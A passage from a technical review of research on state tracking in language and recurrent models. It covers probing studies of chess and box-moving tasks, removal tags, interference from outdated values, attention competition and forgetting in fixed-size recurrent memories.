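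In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested the extension with next-token training. They wrote the shuffling task as Python sessions that rearrange variables and occasionally print some of their values. Only DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the variables reliably, and it kept working on longer sessions. One attention-like head did the tracking. Restricting its range lowered accuracy, but restricting any other head in the same layer had no effect. A pretrained transformer that they trained on similar sessions did worse when the sessions printed values less often. The success of the transformers that saw every state in training may therefore not carry over to models that rarely see one.

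Recurrent models can also forget more literally than transformers, whose earlier activations remain available. A recurrent layer has to fit everything into a state of fixed size, and Gated DeltaNet also multiplies its old state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step. Apart from any other changes, a fact stored $k$ steps ago is scaled by the product of the last $k$ factors. A falling age curve could therefore reflect real decay in the stored state.

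### Chess as a test of the architectures

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compared a transformer with three newer linear recurrent designs on 10 million human chess games. The models received each move as a start square and an end square, and had to output the full game state after it. An answer counted as correct only if all 64 squares and all 11 other labels, such as castling rights and move counters, were right.

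On human games, every design was at least 99.8% accurate from the third of the four sizes upwards. Games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as human games, were harder:

| Layers | Parameters | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 million | 12.4% | 19.4% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| 2 | about 8 million | 39.1% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 4 | about 18 million | 92.5% | 94.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
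| 6 | about 40 million | 97.4% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The recurrent models had a large advantage with few layers, as the theory would suggest, but by six layers the transformer had overtaken one of them. Width increased along with depth, so the comparison can't show which helped the transformer catch up. Negative eigenvalues raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy by 8 points at two layers, but at six layers the version without them was slightly better. Walker and Lyons tested one final model per design and size, so small differences could come from chance in training.

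Full-length random games last about 330 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 69 for the human games. On the random games, the six-layer Gated DeltaNet had the lowest accuracy, 61.2%, compared with 72.9% for the transformer. The Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 87% around move 170 to 13% around move 250, where the transformer's was still 73%.

Much of this collapse came from the move counters, Gated DeltaNet's main weakness. Over the full-length games, it got the counters right only 65.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the transformer. It tracked the board better than the transformer, getting all 64 squares right 87.4% of the time against 81.3%. Splitting the results by position shows when the model fails, but a further split by type of fact is needed to show what it gets wrong. Walker and Lyons did not split the results by how long a piece had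 been on its square, so their benchmark can't yet show whether any of these models becomes less accurate as that time increases.

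## The view that language models work out a state only when asked for it

Othello-GPT predicts a move at every position, and the models that learned to shuffle objects had to give the current order after every action. Ordinary text doesn't require the state this regularly. In a story, a character may put keys in a drawer in the third sentence, and the keys may not be mentioned again for pages. A language model could keep an up-to-date record of every object in case it is mentioned again. Or it could keep no record and collect the answer from the relevant sentences when a question comes. A model that does this has no record that could fade or go out of date between events, so its errors come from collecting the answer incorrectly.

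### From beakers to boxes

Early evidence seemed to favour the view that language models keep a record of the state. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two language models, BART and T5, after further training on short texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text gives the initial contents and then a series of instructions to pour, drain or mix. Linear probes gave the right final contents for 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5. The probes used the activations of the words that describe a beaker's initial contents, near the start of the text. These activations can reflect later instructions because the models' encoders have no causal mask.

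Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models used these activations. They ran each model on one text that drains the first beaker and another that drains the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second run into the first. A model that relied on these activations should then treat both beakers as empty. The share of generated instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from at most 20% to 58% in BART, and from at most 38% to 75% in T5.

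The probe scores look much weaker once the easy cases are set apart. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that each instruction changes at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the tested states were simply the initial ones. In another 24.9%, a beaker had started with liquid and ended up empty, which a single word such as "drain" can give away. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases and on only 3.1% of the rest. The overall figure hid this because the easy cases made up 87.6% of the total:

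$$0.876\times 0.868 + 0.124\times 0.031 \approx 0.76.$$

Kim and Schuster therefore designed the *boxes task*, which requires a model to follow real changes. A text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, and then lists up to 12 operations that put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 4 contains". GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents, but a GPT-3.5 model still listed a box's exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations had affected that box.

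They suspected that training on code made the difference. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this by comparing pairs of models, one of which had extra training on code. The extra training clearly helped the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 but did little for the 7-billion version. CodeLlama, the code-trained Llama 2, was therefore a natural choice for studying the mechanism.

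### Probes for one box and for all seven

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied CodeLlama-13B in most detail and checked many of the results in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-70B. Here is a prompt in their format:

> The spoon is in Box 0, the map is in Box 1, the coin and the bell are in Box 2, the lamp is in Box 3, the shirt is in Box 4, the drum is in Box 5, the rope is in Box 6. Put the pen into Box 4. Remove the bell from Box 2. Move the spoon in Box 0 to Box 4. Box 4 contains the

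The correct answer is the shirt, the pen and the spoon. To see what the model has worked out by this point, they trained three sets of linear probes on the activation of the final "the". Each set has one probe for each of the 100 objects in the dataset.

- An *all-box probe* gives the object's location, with eight possible answers: one of the seven boxes, or none.
- A *queried-box probe* says whether the object is in the box that the last sentence asks about.
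- A *mention probe* says whether the object has appeared in the prompt at all.

In CodeLlama-13B, the all-box probes did poorly, which suggests that the model doesn't keep a record of the whole world. Their accuracy on objects mentioned in the prompt stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where guessing gives about 0.12. Some of that accuracy could come from the queried box, which holds roughly one in seven of the objects. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes also scored highly. The model therefore represents which objects have appeared, but linear probes can't recover the contents of all seven boxes at the last word. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

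The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because one probe has eight possible answers and the other has two. Tang and colleagues put chance at 0.5 for the queried-box probes, but always answering "no" would be right about 85% of the time, since only about one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box. Recall and precision, which they give in an appendix, are more informative. The queried-box probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified were there. With one to three of the 100 objects in the box, random guesses would be right at most 3% of the time. The contents of the queried box can therefore be read from the probes, though far from perfectly.

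The model could still keep a smaller record by storing, at each operation sentence, the new contents of the box that the sentence changes. To test this, Tang and colleagues probed the activation at the box number in each operation sentence. They had put this number after the object so that its activation could draw on the whole event. Accuracy in CodeLlama-13B was 88%, close to the 89% at the final "the". But recall was only 29% and precision 13%, so there was little sign of a running record despite the high accuracy.

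This search covered only the last layer. A model's last layer is mostly used to predict the next token, and in Othello-GPT the board is harder to read from that layer than from the one before it. The probes could therefore have missed a record of the state in the middle layers, at the tokens of the operation sentences.

### Earlier states across the layers

A model that starts computing the state only when it reaches the question could still apply the operations in order, one per layer. In the example, Box 4 first holds the shirt, then the shirt and the pen, and finally the shirt, the pen and the spoon. If the model applied them one at a time, probes for "only the shirt" should do best at a low layer, probes for "the shirt and the pen" at a somewhat higher layer, and probes for the full contents at a still higher one.

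Tang and colleagues trained probes for each of these earlier states at the final "the", using prompts that the model answered correctly. The probes read the earlier states best at about the same layers as the final state, but less accurately. This held for different numbers of operations and in Llama-3.1-70B. The probes for earlier states probably score this well because neighbouring states overlap. The contents of Box 4 before and after the last operation differ by one object, so a probe can get most of the earlier answer right by reading the later one.

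The result is evidence against step-by-step updating at the last position, but not against every way of combining operations in stages. A model that joined neighbouring blocks of operations, as in the permutation experiments, would also not go through a box's earlier states in order there. But it would leave running states at earlier positions, and the probes of the operation sentences showed little sign of these.

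### Looking up an added object

Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B finds an object by swapping the outputs of attention heads between runs on different prompts. They identified four groups of heads, which work in this order:

1. In the sentence that puts the pen into Box 4, heads in low layers bring the pen's place in the text to the box number.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers attend back to the earlier "4" and pick up that place.
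3. Other middle-layer heads carry it to the final "the".
4. Heads in higher layers attend to the word at that place and make the model more likely to output it.

Earlier researchers had found the same chain in texts where nothing changes. The model uses partly different heads for objects in the opening description than for objects that a later sentence adds, but the heads pass information to each other in much the same form in both cases.

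A further test shows that this information is a place in the text rather than the name of an object. The researchers wrote a second prompt with different objects and a different sentence order, then copied its middle-layer activation at the final "the" into the original run. The model then often named the object at the corresponding place in the original prompt rather than one from the second prompt. Until the upper layers, the model therefore seems to represent where the text mentions the box's contents, not the contents themselves.

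### Removal tags

Looking up every object that a sentence has placed in Box 2 would give the wrong answer if a later sentence removed one. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the model's scores for each object with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but the removed object's score rose least, so that object fell in the ranking.

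The model's score for the removed object also fell, though by less, when the object came from a different box than the one in the question. This suggests that the model suppresses a removed object regardless of which box it came from. In the standard task this shortcut always works because no object appears twice. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also showed the pattern, so it does not depend on code training.

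To find where the model records a removal, they trained probes to say whether an object had never been in a given box, was there now or had been removed from it. At about layers 5 to 10, both the object word and the box number in the removal sentence carried this information. Tang and colleagues call it a *remove tag*. They then erased the tag at one word and one layer at a time:

- Erasing it at the object word in a low layer made the model list the removed object again, usually along with the other contents of the box.
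- Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even when they erased it across many layers or pushed the activation towards "there now".

The model therefore uses the tag at the object word. This explains why it suppresses the bell for every box, because a tag on "bell" does not specify a box, while a tag at the box number could have kept track of which box lost the bell. The box number does matter when an object is placed, since erasing the "there now" information at that position made the model leave out the new object.

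### A weakening tag is not forgetting

The tag at the box number appears to fade. At layer 5, the probe's accuracy there falls steadily as more operations come before the sentence, while the tag at the object word stays about equally readable. Tang and colleagues describe this as decay across the context, and suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps models because it shortens the text over which they have to maintain their tags.

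A tag cannot fade after the model has written it, because later words never change earlier activations. The probe reads each tag in the sentence where the removal happens, so the falling accuracy means that the model marks later removals less clearly from the start. At the end of a prompt, the newest tags are therefore the hardest to read, whereas forgetting would make the oldest tags the hardest to read.

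The decline also has little effect on the model's answers, because the model uses the tag at the object word. Erasing that tag brought back the removed object about equally often wherever the sentence came in the prompt. The model does not gather the tags into a running list either. When the researchers probed each box number for all the changes so far, accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

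The pattern is different again for added objects, where erasing the "there now" information had the most effect for operations near the beginning or end of the prompt. If the model's accuracy followed the same pattern, it would be lowest for objects of middle age, whereas Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's accuracy was highest there. Such a dip would come from differences in how well the model looks up parts of the text, without any change in a stored state.

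### Three predicted failures

If removal suppresses an object everywhere, a model should fail whenever the same object belongs in another box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. In the cases where it did, they erased the remove tag at the object word in a single layer. The last two columns give the share of these failures that the erasure fixed at the best layer.

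| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence "removes" an object from a box it was not in | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold objects of the same name, and one is removed | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An object is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The predictions hold well for the smaller model. The 84% may exaggerate the problem, since an instruction to remove a hat from a box without one is odd, and a reader might assume that the writer meant the box with the hat. Objects of the same name don't raise this ambiguity, and the failure rate for them is still 56%. CodeLlama-13B also leaves out objects for other reasons. When a prompt contained one added object and no removals, it named only 66% of the correct objects. The repairs therefore matter because they show that the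 tag caused at least the failures that removing it corrected.

When an object is removed and then put into another box, the older event overrides the newer one, and the model leaves out the object even though it was placed in the latest sentence. An age curve would show this as an error on a recent change, as if the model had not yet updated, although the model need not have an outdated record of the box. Erasing the tag repairs few of these failures, perhaps because the model also has to work out which event came last.

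Llama-3.1-70B makes this mistake on only 1% of prompts, or about three, which is too few for its 50% repair rate to mean much. The model must take some account of the order of events, and it cannot rely only on suppression everywhere. But it still fails in about half of cases where the named box never held the object.

### What the question requires

Someone who thinks that models keep a running state can reply that the boxes task creates little need for one. Othello-GPT needs the state of most of the board to predict each move, whereas a boxes prompt asks about only one of the seven boxes, and only at the end.

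This doesn't fully explain the contrast, because Othello-GPT also represents squares that don't affect the next move. But Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, while the ordinary text used to train a language model probably contains few sentences about numbered boxes.

The wording also reduces the need to keep a running state. "Move the spoon in Box 0 to Box 4" names the object and both boxes, so the latest sentence about the spoon is enough to locate it. An Othello move, by contrast, names the square of the new disc but not the discs it flips. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes models less likely to track the changes step by step, and they offer this as the main reason their results differ from those of the permutation experiments.

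Kim and Schuster had already written a version of the task that removes this help. It includes operations such as "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 5", which don't name the objects, so a model has to know what was in Box 2 at that point. GPT-3.5 did better than a random baseline on this version, but its advantage disappeared quickly as the number of operations grew. A T5 model they trained on the task made almost all its errors on these operations. Tang and colleagues did not probe models on this version, though it would be a fairer test of whether they ever keep a running state.

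Models have the same difficulty with swaps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) gave models a description of three people in a line who change places, then asked whether one person stood to the left or right of another. When Llama3-70B answered directly, it was right 82% of the time after one swap and 54% after two, about the same as guessing. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it was right 84% of the time even after ten swaps. Writing the new order after each swap stores a running state in the text, where the model can look it up. However, GPT-4o scored at least 96% after up to ten swaps without written reasoning, so some models can handle a short series of swaps directly.

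The models' poor performance also limits the evidence from the boxes. With the prompts used for the probes, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes in only 2–29% of cases, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26–56%. When the prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, it got 91% right for boxes changed by one operation and 57% for boxes changed by seven. A model that usually fails may lack a running state that a more successful one has, or the worked examples may change how the same model does the task. The all-box probes would be more informative on the prompts that Llama-3.1-70B answers well.

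Smaller models do better on more natural stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models on short stories about someone tidying a room and moving objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. Pythia models reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters when they only had to prefer the right continuation to a wrong one. But in the published examples, the sentence describing an object's last move also names its new location, so a model could answer correctly by looking up that sentence. Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether models use the same mechanisms in these stories as in the boxes task.

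Dialogues provide some evidence from more natural text. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, probed eight language models on conversations in which a user asks for things such as a hotel or a train. They looked for details such as a name or a time at three points:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Where the user mentioned the detail | 96–99% |
| Three turns later, just before the model acts | 18–31% |
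| Immediately afterwards, once the text names the type of detail needed | 62–94% |

The probe has low accuracy just before the model acts, but it recovers most of the details one step later, when the text specifies which one to retrieve. This suggests that the models retrieve a value on demand, rather than having forgotten the details over the three turns. Some information is already available just before the model acts, since probes can identify fairly well which types of detail the user has specified.

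### How much a failed probe can show

The case against a running record rests mainly on linear probes that failed to find one. This is risky evidence, because linear probes for Othello could hardly tell black discs from white until researchers switched to relative labels. The all-box probes also had limited data, since Tang and colleagues used about 5,000 prompts and, by a rough count, any one object was in any one box in fewer than 100 of them. A probe that learns shared directions for objects and boxes, like the one Lee and colleagues built for Othello's squares, could learn from all the objects at once.

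Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that probes can miss information that is certainly present. Merin took maths word problems and made ten copies of each that differed in a single digit. Any difference between the copies' activations at the last word of the prompt must come from that digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit with average accuracies of 79–88% in three models and 92–97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, got 12–27%. With 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe still reached only 52%.

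The boxes prompts may be an easier case for ordinary probes, because they all follow one template. Merin found that such probes read both numbers almost perfectly on bare additions that differed only in their numbers. Merin's method could still help with the boxes. One could change a single object's location, keep the rest of the prompt the same and ask about a different box. If a probe could then read that location at the last word, the all-box probes would have missed part of the record. But this trace might be only a copy of the sentence that placed the object, not a state the model had worked out.

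Behaviour can also show that a probe has missed something. Dokme and Heck trained probes to tell which of two values a user currently wanted, but the probes did little better than guessing. Where the probes were wrong, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and two models with about 70 billion still chose the right value 76–82% of the time. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports that the reverse can also happen: a model can give an outdated answer while a probe still reads the current value.

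Replacing activations gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on a probe's ability to read them. Merin used two-step problems, where the model needs the result of one small sum to work out another, and asked for the final answer directly. Merin then took the five positions between the end of the first sum and the word before the answer, and replaced their activations in every layer with those from a problem whose first sum had a different result. If the model had worked out the first result early and carried it forward, the final answer should have changed to match. It did so in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, whereas replacing the activations at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88–90%. The replacement at the five positions produced the other problem's final answer in 8% of cases, so the model may do a little of the calculation before the last word.

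Language models can also work out a fact that the text never states, if the question comes first. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that ask for the capital of the country where a city is located. The question comes before the city's name, and the prompt never names the country. Replacing the part of an activation that represented the country usually changed the answer to the new country's capital. At the last word, a probe could still read the country with at least 92% accuracy, but replacing the whole activation there had no effect. By then the model had already used the country to find the answer.

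## Whether an old state is lost or merely not selected

When a model gets a current fact wrong, "forgetting" can mean three things. The fact may be *lost*, in which case nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the alternatives and no probe could recover it. It may be *hard to read*, because the information is there but too faint or in the wrong form for the probe or the model's later layers to use. Or it may be *not selected*, which means a probe reads it well but the model answers with something else, usually an old value that a later event has replaced.

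Because a transformer's earlier columns never change, a fact can be lost only from the column where the model produces its answer. The 2022 claim that Othello-GPT forgets old squares comes from probes of the current column, not from the model's predictions. Those probes would still detect a readable state that the model didn't use, so the state would have to be missing from that column or hard to read there. Language models allow a fuller test because researchers can compare a probe's output with the model's answer.

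### Repeated updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the models had to give the last value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right category. These came from just before the last value when there were few updates, and from further back when there were more. With the most updates, the models also gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to forget the earlier updates barely helped. Psychologists call this pattern *proactive interference*, where earlier learning gets in the way of recalling something newer.

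More updates also make the prompt longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories but less than 5% accurate when asked about all 46. Neither the stream's length alone nor the number of old values per category can explain that drop, because both stayed the same.

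Guo, Fang and colleagues ran a cleaner control in *When Context Changes*. They reassigned a single variable several times and used unrelated lines to keep the prompt at a fixed length. Without reassignment, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in 20-line prompts and 70% in 80-line prompts. With eight old values, those figures were 51% and 38%. In 331 of its 333 failures, the model gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it gave another value from the prompt.

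When the model wrongly answered with an old value, it usually gave the newest one. It did so in all 54 of these errors with two old values, 92 of 113 (81%) with four, and 72 of 164 (44%) with eight. Choosing randomly among the old values would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. From these answers alone, one might conclude that the model updates late, since it often seems to be one event behind.

In other tests, models return different old values. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each of 46 categories. Every model did better overall on the first value. After 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. These averages combine two groups of runs, because with 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest values in a given run was either above 85% or below 5%.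 When there were few updates, wrong answers about the latest value tended to be values from early in the stream. The models had to report on all 46 categories at once, which may explain the difference from the single-variable test.

Chattaraj and Raj liken a model's failure to recall the first value to overwriting a memory. But their evidence consists of the model's answers, and a wrong answer could mean either that the value was lost or that the model failed to select it.

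The format of a question can hide old-value errors. *When Context Changes* reports a test of how well Qwen2.5-7B tracks changing preferences in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (2026), a benchmark of about 2,000 dialogues. The model was about 70% accurate whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82% of its errors in the answers it wrote itself and 29% in multiple choice.

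### Reading the current value when the answer is wrong

Guo and colleagues looked for the current value of a user's preference inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,200 dialogues in which the user changes preferences about meals, music and ways of learning. They trained a linear probe to pick the current value from 21 candidates, using the last layer's activation at the point where the model answers. When the model gave an old value, the probe still gave the current one a mean probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With shuffled labels, the figure was 3.2–6.4%.

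Shuffled labels set a low bar, because a probe could do better just by knowing which values the user had mentioned. The design of the dialogues allows a stricter floor. Equal numbers of them contain one, two, three, four and six old values. A probe that knew every value the user had chosen for the variable, but not their order, would on average give the current value a probability of

$$\frac15\left(\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15+\frac17\right)\approx 0.29.$$

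In half of the dialogues, one of the old values is mentioned again shortly before the question. A probe that had also learned to rule out this value would reach 0.45 on those dialogues. The measured probabilities are far above both baselines, so the activations must carry information about which value is current.

The model computes its answer from the same activation that the probe reads, but through a different linear map. In most of these two models' old-value errors, the probe still favours the current value, so the model has failed to select that value rather than lost it. The current value is slightly harder to read in old-value errors, however. After adjustment for prompt length, the probe gave it a probability about 7 points lower than on correct answers.

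### Competition for attention

Attention offers one explanation of how a model could miss a value that is still available. A head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Suppose the current value's score exceeds the score of each of $k$ old values by $m$. Its share of the attention that goes to all these values is

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m+k}.$$

With $m=2$, the current value's share falls from 88% with one old value to 48% with eight and 10% with 64, although its score does not change. Unrelated lines take attention away from all the values but leave this share the same. The formula, a simplified version of the one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyse, explains why old values do more harm than length, but not why longer prompts also made Qwen err more often. Distance may change the scores themselves. Guo and colleagues prove that rotary position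 encoding, a common way of giving a transformer the order of its tokens, does not guarantee that the latest value gets the highest score.

In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Part of Qwen's gap may come from the mix of dialogues. When Guo and colleagues reran the model on these dialogues, it answered with an old value in 85% of those that repeated an old value near the question and in 15% of the others. Failures and correct answers therefore come mostly from different kinds of prompt, and adjusting for length does not remove that difference.

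Interventions give better evidence that attention matters. Each head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position to set its scores. For 120 of Qwen's failures, Guo and colleagues wrote a matching prompt that the model answered correctly. It contained the same values in the same places, but the earlier ones belonged to other variables. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed:

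| Part copied from the successful run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |

Replacing the current assignment's key made the answer worse, while replacing the old assignments' keys helped considerably. The failures therefore seem to come from old values that match the question too well, not from a damaged record of the current value.

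The much smaller Pythia-160M showed the same separation inside single heads. One head gave the current value 75% of its attention when the model answered correctly and 40% when it answered with an old value, but the information the head would have passed on from the current value's position barely changed. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of errors in held-out examples. Removing random sets of heads corrected 8.7% on average, though some sets corrected almost 30%.

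Guo and colleagues also redirected attention from the old values to the current one. Setting the strength separately for each prompt corrected 2,558 of 2,848 old-value errors (90%) across five models, and at least 98% of correct answers stayed correct. The method needs a program that already has the current value, so its success shows that the models could still retrieve the value but doesn't show that misdirected attention caused every error. With a fixed strength, the method corrected 208 of 487 errors in Qwen2.5-7B and only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B.

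### When attention finds the right item

A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, which asks whether each letter in a list matches the one $N$ places earlier. The models often mistook *lures*, letters that matched the one at a neighbouring distance, for true matches. In the 2-back task, they typically answered "match" to 79% of lures and 4% of other non-matches.

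On true matches that the models missed, the most important heads attended to the wrong place in only 7–16% of cases. On lures, attention usually went to the lure, but a linear probe could still detect that the letter was at the wrong distance. In the 2-back task, the probe correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

Gong then tried two repairs and measured their effect with $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't tell matches from non-matches and rises as it tells them apart better. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised $d'$ by at most 0.05 in the typical case. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the target raised it by 0.60. Gong concludes that the contents of other items interfere with the decision after attention has found the target.

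This does not directly contradict the results on updated values. Sharpening concentrates attention on whatever already has the highest score, so when an old value has that score, redirecting attention can help but sharpening can't. The tasks also differ, since N-back requires a yes-or-no judgement about position. But Gong's results show that attention isn't necessarily at fault when a value is readable and the answer is still wrong.

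### Between the update and the question

Guo and colleagues tracked failures in Pythia-160M by cutting each conversation off at several points and asking the same question each time. The model favoured the old value immediately after the update in 39 of 121 failures, and only after later text in the other 82. The probe's mean probability for the current value fell from 0.81 after the update to 0.35 at the final question, where shuffled labels gave at most about 0.22.

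The update was then repaired by replacing the key of the current assignment with one from a dialogue that the model got right. This repair corrected 92.8% of failures when the question followed immediately, but 8.7% when the remaining turns came first.

In the last column measured, the current value was hard to read but not lost. The result looks like forgetting because a value that was easy to read became harder to read as more text arrived, but each probability comes from a new column. The remaining turns also mentioned the old value again, and the repair did not change that mention, so the result can't show whether the damage came from the mention or from the amount of text.

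In a separate test, Guo and colleagues took 600 dialogues in which the user describes an old preference as no longer current, and moved only this remark, from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. The age of the current value was the same in both versions, so a curve based on that age would not show the cause. How recently the text mentioned a competing value also matters. GPT-4o gave no old-value answers in either version.

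### Stronger models and longer histories

Models that reason at length before answering do much better on plain reassignment. In a test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 for recalling the latest values and 178 for recalling the first ones, on a scale that ends at about 188.

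Guo and colleagues found many more failures when the updates depended on each other. They wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 16 slots and 2,048 operations. Each operation moved the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle, except for some that had no effect because they were cancelled or took place in a test area. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40 and ran out of output space in another nine. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt listed the final contents.

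All 13 of Opus 4.8's wrong answers named something that had been in the slot earlier. Guo and colleagues count these as old-value errors, but almost any wrong answer would count as one, because the contents of a slot change hundreds of times over such a log and nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot at some point.

The model's written reasoning is more informative. In one published example, Opus 4.8 correctly traced a slot's contents backwards through 210 changes and then misread one cycle of four slots. It never worked out the current contents, so it had no value to lose or fail to select. In these logs, as in the permutation tasks, each change acts on the result of the earlier ones, whereas a reassigned preference only replaces the previous one.

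### Loss in a memory of fixed size

Recurrent models can lose a value outright, because their stored state has a fixed size. In the simplest form of *linear attention*, this state is a matrix $S_t$. It stores a value vector $v_t$ under a key vector $k_t$ and retrieves what it has stored under a key by multiplying:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad \text{reading for } k = S_tk.$$

Suppose a story puts a lamp first in the pantry and then in the bedroom, and both events use the same key of length 1. If no other keys overlap with it, reading with that key returns the sum of "pantry" and "bedroom". Both values survive, but the sum doesn't show which came later. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that this rule lets conflicting values accumulate because it doesn't account for what the memory already holds for a key.

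DeltaNet corrects the old entry instead of adding to it:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top.$$

With $\beta_t=1$, reading the lamp's key gives exactly "bedroom". Two stories that differed only in the lamp's stored location now have identical memories, so no probe of that memory could recover the first location. With $\beta_t=0.5$, the reading is half "bedroom" and half the previous value. Erasing an old value is useful when it is out of date.

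The harm comes from overlapping keys. If another object's key $k'$ has length 1 and $k_t^\top k'=0.3$, a full correction to the lamp also adds 30% of that correction to the reading for the other object, which has not moved. A memory with keys of $d$ numbers can hold at most $d$ keys without overlap. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that retrieval degrades gradually beyond that limit. In such a memory, each unrelated event can make an unchanged fact harder to read, as the 2022 account of forgetting suggested for Othello-GPT.

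Even in these models, a missing fact may never have entered the memory properly. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied this in two Mamba models. The prompt named a person and then gave a phone book, so a model needed to keep only one entry. Putting the word "target" before that entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. In a version with professions instead of phone numbers, marking the correct entry also let probes read it better from the recurrent state, and from earlier layers.

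Mamba uses a *gate* to control how strongly each token changes the stored state. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from the marked prompt into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked prompt's level. The model had room for the entry but stored it too weakly. It usually identified the entry as relevant only in higher layers, after the layers that mattered most for storing it.

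Probing only a model's ordinary activations, which pass from layer to layer, could also make information seem lost when it is still in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, searched both places in Mamba models for intermediate results that the model needs to reach an answer, such as the correct form of a misspelt word. In Mamba-2, their recovery score for corrected words was 0.71 in the recurrent state and 0.30 in the ordinary activations. In tests with long word lists, earlier words also stayed readable in the recurrent state while their readability in the ordinary activations changed.

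### Retaining a fact and revising one

A good memory has to keep facts that still hold and replace those that have changed. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, trained models on questions that test both. They took event logs from TextWorld, a text-adventure generator, and asked about each fact only after a long delay. In a *retention* question, the answer stays the same throughout the delay. In a *revision* question, the fact has changed at least once, and the delay starts after its last change. A model that always kept the first value it saw would do well on retention and fail every revision question.

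The distinction also helps sort errors. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) shows that external memory systems for AI agents can have similar overall scores but behave differently when they should update a fact and when they should preserve one.

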